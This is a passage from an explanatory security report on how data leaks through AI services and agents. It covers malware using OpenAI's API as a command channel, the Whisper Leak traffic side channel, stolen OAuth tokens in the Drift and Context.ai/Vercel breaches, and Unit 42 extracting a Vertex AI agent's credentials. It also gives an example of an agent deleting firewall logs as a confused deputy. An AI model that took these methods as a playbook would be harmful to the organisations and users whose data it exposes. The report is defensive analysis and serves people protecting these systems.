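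Legitimate answers also complicate the limit. A service that sends 100 million 2-kilobyte answers a day sends out 200 GB. The laboratory can't cap that at 10 GB, so it has to let answers through a separate, monitored path and apply the strict limit to everything else. Distillation takes data out through the answer path. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges each returned 4 kilobytes, the total would be about 600 GB over three months, or less than 7 GB a day.

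### An approved provider as the carrier

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team investigated an intrusion in which the attackers had been inside an organisation's network for months. They had installed malware that received its orders through OpenAI. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes how it worked:

1. The malware connected to OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom assistants, with an API key stored in its own code.
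2. It looked in that account for a message from the attackers. The message might tell it to wait, or contain an encrypted command.
3. It decrypted the command and ran it on the victim's machine.
4. It encrypted the result and posted it to the same account, where the attackers could collect it.

The attackers used OpenAI to pass messages. OpenAI's review found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not used its models, so training a model to resist prompt injection or filtering its answers would have made no difference. Microsoft does not say how much data left this way. It judged that the aim was long-term espionage, which may need only the results of a few well-chosen commands.

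OpenAI disabled the key and the account, and had already scheduled the Assistants API for retirement in August 2026. Microsoft stresses that the attackers did not exploit a flaw. They used ordinary features for storing and reading messages. Retiring the API removes this malware's channel, but attackers could still use the same method through the many other online services that have these features.

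The malware contacted a normal-looking destination, but it ran inside Microsoft Visual Studio utilities, which have no obvious reason to call an AI provider. Microsoft published a search that lists each program connecting to OpenAI's API, with the number of devices and days involved. A company that expects such traffic from only two applications can investigate any others. This works less well on developers' machines, where new AI tools appear every week.

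A company could also send all its AI traffic through a gateway that adds the company's own API key and rejects requests with any other. The malware used the machine's normal web proxy unless the attackers had specified another one, so its requests would probably have reached such a gateway. The gateway would have rejected them because they carried the attackers' key, and the same rule would block uploads to an attacker's file storage at an approved provider. It would not stop malware that uses the company's key through the gateway, but the results would then be in the company's account, and the attackers would need another way to get into it.

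### What a stolen API key opens

An API key always lets its holder use the service and bill the account it belongs to. According to Anthropic, the resellers behind the distillation campaigns got access with keys stolen from legitimate companies. A key may also give access to stored data, depending on the provider. If the API can list and return uploaded files, saved conversations or logs, a thief whose key has sufficient permissions can read them without prompting a model.

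Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes how keys that were never secret gained this power. For more than ten years, Google told developers that keys for services such as Google Maps were safe to publish, and developers put them in the source of their web pages, where any visitor can read them. The keys only identified the project to bill. Google then let the same keys work for Gemini. Once anyone in a company enabled the Gemini API for a project, that project's existing unrestricted keys could open its uploaded files and cached content, and Google did not warn the developers who had published those keys.

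Leon's employer, Truffle Security, searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. They belonged to banks, security companies, recruiting firms and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

The number is a count of keys that Gemini would accept, not of keys that led to private files. The researchers tested Google's own key only by requesting a list of available models. Some of the projects may have stored nothing, and Leon reports no theft of stored data. Truffle Security also makes a scanner for leaked keys. Even so, Google first called the behaviour intended, then changed its mind after seeing examples from its own websites, which suggests that the problem was real and not obvious even to Google.

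Google began blocking the exposed keys from accessing Gemini in December 2025. It also planned to make new AI Studio keys work only with Gemini by default. Google was still working on the underlying cause when Leon published in February 2026. Willison (2026) pointed out that this mistake is easy to make without understanding that the services share keys.

Companies can check which of their projects have the Gemini API switched on, then look for published keys in those projects. Leon suggests starting with the oldest keys, because developers are most likely to have published those on Google's advice. Rotating a key or narrowing its scope limits what a thief can do with it. Deleting uploaded files once a job has finished also helps, because a thief could otherwise use a stolen key to read them.

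### What encrypted replies reveal

A person on the same Wi-Fi network as Dana can't read an encrypted conversation with a chatbot but can see when each piece of data arrives and how large it is. Encryption barely changes the size:

$$\text{size(encrypted)} = \text{size(original)} + C$$

where $C$ is a constant. Chatbots that stream their answers often send each token separately. A long word makes a larger packet than a short one, so an answer produces a pattern of sizes and delays, and answers on the same topic tend to produce similar patterns.

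In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether software could recognise a topic from this pattern. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and times, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

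The researchers scored each classifier by *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic, and *recall*, the share of conversations about the topic that it flagged. A summary score combines the two over all possible settings, with 100% as perfect. The published results table shows the best classifier scoring above 98% for 12 of the 28 models, although the text of the paper gives 17. Scores were 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

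Real surveillance is harder because hardly anyone is asking about the topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. For 17 models they projected 100% precision while catching up to 20% of the relevant conversations. That would mean no false alarms at all, which is more than the experiment can establish. If $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of unrelated conversations flagged by mistake, then

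$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000 f}$$

For several models, the projected precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of those collected, would give the same 10.5%. The 100% therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of a few thousand conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags one unrelated conversation in 10,000 would probably raise none in that test either, yet its precision at 20% recall would be only 17%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively, but also note that more training data improved the attack and that longer conversations might reveal more.

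A classifier that is right one time in six would still help an observer a lot if the alternative is watching 10,000 people. The main danger is to individuals, such as someone asking about a protest in a country that punishes it. A company loses less this way than through any of the other channels, because the observer has to choose a topic in advance and collect examples from the same model, and learns only that somebody asked about that topic.

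McDonald and Bar Or tried three fixes on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was among the harder models to protect. Adding random text to each packet lowered the summary score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, though this fix worked much better on most other models. Injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

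The Whisper Leak researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that random padding made the attack no longer a practical risk on Microsoft's own service. The attack's score of 92.9% with padding may be consistent with that, because a small drop in score can matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the original tests, a model with a best score of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall.

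Users whose provider has not fixed the problem can turn off streaming, if the product allows it, so that an observer sees little more than the total length of the answer. Microsoft also suggests a VPN, which hides the pattern from others on the Wi-Fi network but not from the VPN company.

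## How do service accounts and access tokens held by AI products lead to mass theft?

An AI product that works in its customers' mailboxes and databases holds credentials for every customer who has connected it. A thief who breaks into the vendor may be able to steal all of those credentials at once, whereas a stolen API key usually gives access to only one account.

### How an AI product gets and keeps its tokens

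Suppose Dana connects the mail assistant to the company mailbox. With OAuth, this usually works as follows:

1. Dana clicks "Connect", and the assistant's website sends the browser to the mail provider.
2. Dana logs in there with a password and perhaps a code from a phone. The provider lists the permissions the assistant wants, called *scopes*, and Dana approves them.
3. The provider sends the browser back to the assistant's website with a one-time code.
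4. The vendor's server exchanges this code, together with a secret that identifies the vendor, for two tokens. The *access token* opens the mailbox but typically expires after an hour or so. The *refresh token* lasts much longer, often until somebody revokes it, and serves only to obtain new access tokens.
5. The vendor stores the refresh token and uses it whenever the assistant needs the mailbox again.

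An agent that works overnight needs a refresh token because nobody is there to log in. The vendor has to store that token where its servers can use it. Agarwal, writing for the security company Averlon, explains that the AI company Context.ai stored its users' Google tokens in its Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account.

A thief who copies Dana's refresh token normally also needs the vendor's secret. The vendor's servers use the two together, so an intruder there may well find both and can then get new access tokens from any computer. Dana's password and phone don't stop the thief, because the provider asked for them only in step 2. Changing the password doesn't always cancel the tokens. The thief doesn't need prompt injection, and the mail provider sees requests that look like they come from an app Dana approved.

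A customer has little control over this risk, and it grows with every connection. If a company gives tokens to $k$ vendors, and each has an independent probability $q$ of losing them in a given year, the chance that at least one vendor does so is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

With thirty vendors and a 1% chance for each, that comes to about 26%.

### How the thieves got Drift's tokens

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, so Salesloft held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce databases.

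Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page of security notices, traces the theft to Salesloft's GitHub account. Between March and June 2025, an intruder downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens.

Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, dates the intruder's first activity to 22 March. It found that the intruder used GitHub personal access tokens, which stand in for a developer's password, to look for further secrets. The intruder also copied code and secrets stored in environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. The intruder may have used one of those secrets to get into the AWS environment, but Salesloft has not said so. Mandiant did not explain in its published summary how the intruder first got into GitHub.

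CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had also not explained why it kept OAuth tokens in its cloud environment. A chat agent that updates Salesforce at any hour needs constant access to its tokens, so it would be more useful to know whether Salesloft had encrypted them with a key that the intruder couldn't get from the same environment. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes the Google analyst Tyler McLellan as saying that one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of "any Drift linked organization". If so, Salesloft had not effectively separated one customer's tokens from another's.

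### Ten days in August 2025

The thieves started using the customers' tokens on 8 August, 139 days after the first known activity in GitHub, and continued until at least 18 August. According to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), they ran queries to count a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, fetch details of recently active users, and export records in bulk. They used a Python tool to automate the process for each victim.

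The thieves were mainly after more credentials. Customers may paste a log or configuration file containing a password into a support request. The thieves searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Salesloft's notices also describe a query that searched for known patterns of secrets while the records were still in Salesforce.

The network company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of the theft from its own Salesforce database:

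| Date in August 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The thief tests an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, and the test fails |
| 12 | The thief logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce with the stolen Drift credential and lists the types of record |
| 13–14 | The thief studies the support cases, counts accounts, contacts and users, and checks how many requests Salesforce allows |
| 16 | The thief counts the support cases |
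| 17 | The thief exports the text of the cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds, then deletes the export job 24 seconds later |
| 20 | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The thief had been looking around for four and a half days before the export, but an alarm set off by the export itself would have left almost no time to react. Deleting the job removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

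Cloudflare used Drift for a chat window where visitors to its website could contact the company. The credential behind the chat window could also export the text of Cloudflare's support cases in bulk. The cases included contact details and 104 working or formerly working Cloudflare API tokens that customers had sent to support. Those customers were at risk even if they had no connection with Drift. Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

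Other victims included the security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, The Record reported. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were affected, according to a later report by The Hacker News. That count leaves out victims that made no public statement, though Google's figure may include companies that had nothing stolen. Cloudflare said that hundreds of organisations were affected, which suggests that the true number is much closer to Google's.

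The early warnings understated the problem. Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). It also told customers who didn't use the Salesforce connection that they were not affected. Google found on 28 August that this was wrong, because on 9 August the thieves had used tokens from another feature, Drift Email, to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. (Workspace is Google's package of email, calendar and documents for companies.) Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

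Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the service that issued it. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs to 5 September, more than two weeks after Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens, so revoking them evidently didn't end the suspicious activity at Salesloft.

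### From Context.ai to Vercel

The Drift thieves targeted Drift's customers, but the 2026 breach of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers, began with an AI product that Vercel had never bought.

In June 2025, Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a product for individuals. Its agents made documents, presentations and spreadsheets, and could also act in a user's other applications if the user allowed it. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google Workspace settings apparently permitted this, so one employee could give an outside company broad access to a work account.

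In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it believed was affected, and shut down the environment along with AI Office Suite. It concluded only in April, after Vercel shared information, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens.

Shutting down the servers doesn't cancel tokens that a thief has already copied, because Google decides whether to accept them. Context.ai does not say whether it revoked its users' tokens in March, and neither it nor Vercel says when the thief used the Vercel employee's token, so it is unclear whether revoking the tokens immediately would have prevented the breach. A vendor should still revoke every token it held, because making users reconnect is a small problem compared with leaving a stolen token active.

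According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there moved into Vercel's internal systems. Vercel doesn't explain how each step worked. A thief with access to someone's email can often request a login link or reset a password elsewhere, but Vercel has not said that this happened.

Once inside, the attacker targeted customers' environment variables, where developers keep the API keys and database passwords that their websites need. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value back. The attacker listed and decrypted variables without this mark, which Vercel calls "non-sensitive" even though they could still contain secrets. Vercel told customers to replace any keys, tokens and database credentials stored in these variables. It warned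 that deleting a project would not help, because a stolen password still works at the service it belongs to.

Vercel said that the breach affected a "limited subset" of customers and later found a small number of additional accounts, but it gave no total. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and others also checked the software packages that Vercel publishes, which developers worldwide install in their own projects, and found no tampering. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

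How the Vercel breach began is less certain than headlines suggest. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* traces it to a Context.ai employee whose computer was infected in February 2026 with Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved passwords. The browser history showed searches for Roblox cheats, a common source of such infections. The stolen data included credentials for Google Workspace and several developer services. Hudson Rock considers it "highly probable" that the intruder got in this way, largely because it has no other infected Context.ai computer on record. The timing fits, but Hudson Rock only knows about infections in its database, and neither Vercel's statement nor Context.ai's mentions this one. Hudson Rock also sells early warnings about stolen passwords, so it benefits from the claim that a prompt warning would have prevented the whole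 attack. Trend Micro nonetheless treats the infection as the start of the intrusion.

The attacker's identity is uncertain. Someone using the name ShinyHunters, a known criminal group, offered to sell the data stolen from Vercel. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* quotes a Google analyst who thought the seller was probably an impostor.

CyberScoop adds that Vercel and Context.ai each partly blame the other. Both were at fault. Context.ai lost the token, while Vercel let an employee grant such broad access and stored customers' secrets in a form that an intruder could decrypt. Vercel has since launched a service that issues short-lived tokens to agents. Its announcement, *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko, 2026), points out that storing a long-lived token in a vault makes it harder to steal but no less dangerous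 once stolen.

### The identity that comes with a Vertex AI agent

A company that builds its own agent on a cloud platform doesn't have to give a token to an AI start-up. But the agent's code still has to run under an identity, and the platform may supply one with far more access than the agent needs.

Vertex AI is Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI systems, and its Agent Engine hosts agents. When a customer deployed an agent there, Google attached a *service agent*, a service account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can use the customer's resources. In *Double Agents*, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, tested what someone could do with that account.

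The researchers deployed an agent with a tool they had written to steal the agent's credentials. Whenever anyone called the agent, the tool queried the *metadata service*, the internal address from which cloud computers get their credentials, and returned an access token for the service agent. The researchers then used the token outside the agent.

The AI agent's credentials allowed anyone who obtained them to list and read every file in every storage bucket (a container for files) in the customer's Google Cloud project. Suppose a company deploys an agent to answer questions about delivery dates in the same project where it stores contracts and database backups. The agent may need only one small file of dates, but anyone who obtains its credentials can also read the contracts and backups.

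The token also came with scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, which customers couldn't edit. This sounds worse than it was. In Google's cloud, a scope limits which services a token can be used with, and a separate system called Identity and Access Management (IAM) sets what the account behind the token is allowed to do. An action needs both:

$$\text{what a token can do} = \text{its scopes} \cap \text{the account's permissions}$$

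The service agent had both the scopes and the permissions for storage by default. For Gmail and the other Workspace services it had only the scopes, so the researchers could not read anyone's mail. The danger is that an administrator might later grant the account a Workspace permission for some harmless purpose, without knowing that the account already had the matching scope.

The researchers also downloaded the private Google software images that Agent Engine runs on, listed others they had not known about, and found references to an internal Google storage bucket that they could not open. Google confirmed that its controls prevent the worst possibility, which was that an attacker could use one customer's stolen credentials to alter the images that run every customer's agents.

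The experiment shows how much a malicious agent could take, but the researchers deployed that agent themselves. A real attacker would have to get code into the victim's project. Unit 42 suggests that a developer might install a ready-made agent from the internet without realising it contains a malicious tool. Prompt injection might also work if the agent can run code. An agent that can only load web addresses is a harder target, because Google's metadata service refuses requests that lack a special header.

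The attacker could also be an employee with few permissions. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), published by the security company XM Cyber, describes two ways such a user could move into the more powerful service agent roles in Vertex AI's default configuration, one of them in Agent Engine. The service agent identity is therefore dangerous even in a company that never installs an outsider's agent.

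In response to Unit 42, Google rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can access. Google has also changed the deployment process since the research, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not report any reduction in the default permissions. Google advises customers to replace the default identity with a service account they create, with only the permissions the agent needs. Customers have to make this change themselves, and those who never read the documentation keep the default permissions.

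### How the cases compare

| | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai and Vercel | Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's AWS environment | Context.ai's AWS environment, probably after malware infected an employee's computer | An agent that the researchers deployed |
| Credential | Customers' OAuth tokens, mostly for Salesforce | One employee's OAuth token for Google Workspace | Access token of the default service agent |
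| Reach | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | Secrets of an undisclosed number of Vercel customers | All stored files in one customer's project, and some private Google software |
| Duration | 139 days from the first known activity to the first data theft, then about 10 days of theft | About two months from the suspected infection to disclosure | No known attack. The agent could fetch a new token each time someone called it |
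| Role of AI | The stolen tokens belonged to an AI chat agent | An AI agent product had asked for broad access | The agent's default identity had too much access |

The Vercel theft began with a single token but exposed many companies, because the employee's account led to a place where other companies kept their secrets. The number of stolen tokens is therefore a poor measure of the damage. Vercel also warned that the compromise of Context.ai's Google app might affect hundreds of other users at many organisations.

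Drift's AI features played no part in the theft, and the thieves could have used any other product with the same access to Salesforce. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) describes similar thefts through Gainsight and Klue, two other business software companies connected to Salesforce, and reports that none of them relied on a flaw in Salesforce. Nobody manipulated a model in any of the three cases. The article attributes all three thefts to ShinyHunters, whereas Google's 2025 report tracked the Drift thieves under a separate label, UNC6395.

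Klue, which gathers information about its customers' competitors, noticed an intrusion on 12 June 2026. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the thief had reached customers' data in Salesforce and other sales platforms. At least five cybersecurity firms confirmed that the breach had affected them (Poireault, 2026, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*). The cybersecurity industry had seen how such an attack works in the Drift theft ten months earlier, so awareness is evidently not enough to prevent one.

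AI had more to do with the breadth of access at Context.ai. An agent that works across someone's applications needs permission to use them, and a user who doesn't know in advance what it will need is tempted to allow everything. A chatbot that only answers questions from its own documents doesn't need those permissions.

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, also suspected that the attackers were "significantly accelerated by AI", because they moved fast and knew Vercel's systems well. He may be right, but speed is weak evidence of AI use, since Salesforce's ordinary export function let the Drift thief copy Cloudflare's support cases in under four minutes.

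AI products also increasingly hold credentials for other AI products. In October 2026, a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). OpenCode told those users to revoke their keys.

A company can't find all these connections by reviewing its contracts. Vercel, for example, had no contract with Context.ai. A Google Workspace administrator can list the outside apps that employees have connected to their accounts. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's app so that other companies could search for it in that list.

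## Which access restrictions limit what can be taken?

Once a company knows which agents and outside apps hold its credentials, it can reduce what each credential gives access to. What can be taken depends largely on whose permissions an agent uses when it fetches data.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

Suppose a company gives its contract assistant a shared **service account** that can read every contract. Sam, who sells in the north, can't open contracts from the south. He asks the assistant what discount a southern customer gets. The assistant searches using the service account, the database allows it, and Sam gets the answer without breaking in or writing an unusual prompt. The company could instruct the model to respect sales regions, but the model might not comply, and the database still couldn't distinguish Sam's questions from anyone else's.

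The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with the American agencies CISA and NSA, the UK's NCSC and others, also warns against giving agents more access than they need. One example is a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In another, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file. When an employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs. This is a confused deputy attack that requires no injected instructions from an outsider.

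An agent can also run with its **builder's credentials**, which is convenient because the builder can connect it with their own login. Everyone who uses the agent then gets the builder's access. If the finance director built it, a trainee can query the director's files. The agent's access also changes whenever the builder changes jobs, and the logs record every user's actions under the builder's name. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, describes people giving agents their own credentials as a common pattern and criticizes it for making it unclear who did what.

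With **delegation**, the agent acts on behalf of the current user. If $U$ is what the user may do, $A$ is what the agent may do, and $T$ is what the token for this task permits, then

$$\text{reach} = U \cap A \cap T$$

With a shared service account, $U$ no longer applies. Under delegation, Sam's question about the southern customer returns nothing. An injected instruction could still collect everything Sam can open, so delegation helps least when the user is an administrator.

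Some agents don't act for a particular user, such as an indexing job that reads every mailbox in a company. The company can still restrict access by storing a list of permitted readers with each passage. When someone searches the index, the search software can drop passages that person may not read before the results reach the model.

### Passing on authority without passing on the token

An agent often reaches data through several services. If it forwards Dana's token to each of them, any one of them can use the token wherever it works. *Token exchange* replaces it with a narrower token for each service:

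1. Dana signs in through the company's identity provider, which handles staff logins, and the assistant receives a token that identifies Dana.
2. The assistant needs the contract database. It sends this token to an authorization server, proves its own identity, and asks for a token for the database.
3. The server checks whether Dana may use the database through this assistant. If so, it issues a short-lived token that names both of them and works only there.
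4. The database applies Dana's permissions and logs that the assistant acted for Dana.

An attacker can't open the mailbox with the token copied from the database, but someone who takes over the assistant can still request new tokens, at least for users who have recently signed in.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) extends the method to services run by other companies, provided that the assistant and the service trust the same identity provider. The proposal was still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, when WorkOS, a login software vendor, described the May 2026 revision.

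### Narrowing what a token opens

A mail assistant that only writes summaries needs a **scope** for reading mail and none for sending or deleting it. Giving each tool its own token limits access further, because somebody who tampers with the calendar tool can't use its token to read mail. But scopes are often coarse, and permission to read mail usually covers the whole mailbox. NIST points to newer standards, such as Rich Authorization Requests, that let an application ask for more specific access.

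**Read-only access** prevents an agent from deleting records or writing stolen data into a shared document, but it doesn't prevent the agent from reading data. The thieves who exported Salesforce records with Drift's tokens needed only to read them.

**Row-level access** limits which records a database returns, and can remove most of an attack's value. Suppose a support agent serves 10,000 customers, and for each conversation the software gives it a token that opens only that customer's records. An attacker who writes to the agent with hidden instructions can then steal only their own order history. The copy of McKinsey's customer-service agent that Zenity attacked had no such limit and returned dozens of other customers' records. The software has to identify the customer reliably, for instance through a login, because anyone can forge the sender's name on an email.

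Choosing permissions is harder for an agent that plans its own work. In the NIST discussion paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do, but they don't answer the question. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still collecting comments for a planned demonstration project.

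The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends giving an agent little access at first, issuing credentials for a high-impact action only when the agent needs to perform it, and withdrawing the extra rights when that subtask ends. An injected instruction can then trigger the action only if it arrives during that subtask. This takes more engineering than issuing a permanent token, and someone still has to decide which requests for more access to grant.

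### Making a stolen token useless

A **short-lived token** limits how long a thief can use it. This matters less than one might expect, because exports are fast. The thief who took Cloudflare's support cases exported them in 202 seconds. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment has at least that much time left with probability

$$\frac{3600 - 202}{3600} \approx 94\%$$

The short lifetime would also have hindered the same thief, who spent four and a half days exploring the database before the export. But Konthalapally writes in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* that the Drift thieves also had refresh tokens. Shortening the life of access tokens does little if refresh tokens are stored beside them.

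A company can also tie a token to a **network address**, so that the service rejects it from anywhere else. This stopped the Drift thieves at Okta, an identity software company that used Drift. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token to access the company's Salesforce database, and that the attempts failed because they came from an unapproved address. Okta profits from interest in access controls, but it found the attempts in its logs and matched them to traces Google published.

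Other Drift customers could also have restricted their API tokens to known IP addresses. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), Salesforce already offered this restriction, and both Drift and Gainsight had published the addresses they connected from before thieves stole their tokens. Okta credits the same set of controls with protecting it in the Gainsight theft that autumn. A US defence security guide reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025) also tells administrators to accept API tokens only from known address ranges.

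Restricting access by network address has gaps. Okta complains that many providers of online software don't offer it. The check was also easy to apply to the Drift thieves because, as Kaplan (2025) notes in *The Salesloft Breach*, they connected through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Requests sent from inside Drift's own cloud environment would probably have passed. A service also has to check the address on every request. Okta says in a support note that its own login service checks it only when a user first signs in, so someone can later use a refresh token from an unapproved network.

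A **key-bound token** works only for a client that can prove it holds a specific private key. In Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a standard that NIST and Okta recommend, the client signs each request with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key recorded for the token. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce the signature.

The private key needs better protection than the token, or the thief will take both. A vendor can keep the key in a hardware module that signs requests but never releases it. An intruder on the vendor's server could still request signatures from the module, but would have to stay on the server, which gives the vendor more chance to notice the intrusion.

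### One identity per agent, and a way to cancel it

When ten agents share one service account, each has every permission that any of them needs. An administrator can't tell from the logs which agent exported a file, and has a reason to wait before acting on a suspicion about one agent, because cancelling the account stops all ten. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving every agent its own identity and keys, listing these in a registry, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't listed.

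Separate identities make it practical to revoke credentials quickly, but revoking one doesn't always end access at once. Many services check a signed access token without contacting its issuer, so they go on accepting it until it expires. A thief may therefore keep access for up to an hour with a one-hour token, or up to a month with a thirty-day token. The joint guidance describes a support agent that keeps using permission decisions it stored at start-up. An attacker who takes over one of its components can therefore call sensitive account functions that should have needed a new check each time. The agencies recommend checking identity and permission at each request, which slows requests somewhat and makes the checking service a point of failure.

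### Keeping the secret away from the model

A model can't reveal a password that never enters its context. A *credential broker* makes this possible by adding the secret to a request after the model has written it:

1. The model asks for invoice 4417 in a tool call that contains no credential.
2. The broker, a separate program that the agent can't alter, checks whether this agent may read invoices.
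3. It adds the key for the invoice system and sends the request there. It doesn't send that key anywhere else, whatever address the model supplies.
4. It returns the invoice, after making sure that the reply doesn't contain the key.

Claude Code's sandbox does part of this by using placeholder keys. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's paper, proposes splitting a coding agent into three containers, which separately hold the untrusted agent, a broker, and the program that performs privileged actions.

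A broker prevents an attacker from using an injected instruction to steal the key and use it later from another computer. The attacker can still use the instruction to make the agent request invoices, since the broker will fetch any invoice the agent may read. The broker also holds many secrets in one place, as Drift did, so a company that installs one has to guard it more carefully than the agent. The company must also remove other copies of the keys from configuration files and logs, where an agent that runs code may find them.

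### What MCP requires and what it leaves open

The current MCP specification covers some of these restrictions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) set the following rules for connections over the web:

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Using authorization at all | Optional |
| Naming the intended server when requesting a token | Required |
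| Rejecting tokens issued for another server | Required |
| Forwarding the client's token to another service | Forbidden |
| Requesting only the scopes an operation needs | Recommended |
| Issuing short-lived access tokens | Recommended |

Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate directly with the client should not follow these rules. They take their credentials from the local environment, which an agent with shell access to the same machine may also be able to read.

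Because an MCP server may not forward the token it receives, it needs a separate one for the mailbox or database behind it. The specification doesn't settle how that token should reflect the user. If the server's developer uses a single service account with broad access, the server can follow every rule in the table and still give Sam the southern contracts. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026), written before the July revision, says that companies were improvising this part. *MCP's Auth Hardening* (Tigera, 2026) found that the release candidate for that revision still left out delegation, agent identity, checks on each request and audit logs. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the revision's six changes as clarifications of established practice.

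One of those clarifications works against least privilege. When an agent needs another permission, its client should request the new scope along with all those it requested before, so that the agent keeps its existing permissions. An agent that reads a file in the morning and sends an email at noon may therefore hold both permissions all afternoon. This saves users from repeated approval screens but conflicts with the joint guidance, which advises withdrawing extra rights when a subtask ends. A company that wants the stricter behaviour has to build it, for instance by starting each task with a new token.

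An optional extension, described in Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, moves some access decisions from employees to administrators by letting a company set central rules for who may reach which MCP server. The identity provider signs a short-lived statement that a user may reach a specific server through a specific client, and the client exchanges it for an access token, according to Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*. *EMA readiness* reports that the extension became stable in June 2026, with support from Okta, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven providers of MCP servers. The extension can't control connections to services that don't support it.

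Vendors' figures on poor access management need careful reading. Hyrax (2026) repeats a finding by the security company Astrix that only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth. The rest were not necessarily open to anyone, since some may have used API keys and, under the MCP specification, local servers should not use its OAuth procedure. Ngiam, writing for a company that sells MCP access controls, cites an IBM finding that 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper AI access controls. The figure has no comparison group. If organisations without an incident lacked these controls just as often, it would not be evidence that the controls prevent incidents.

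### The restrictions applied to Drift, Context.ai and Vertex AI

| Restriction | Drift | Context.ai and Vercel | Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
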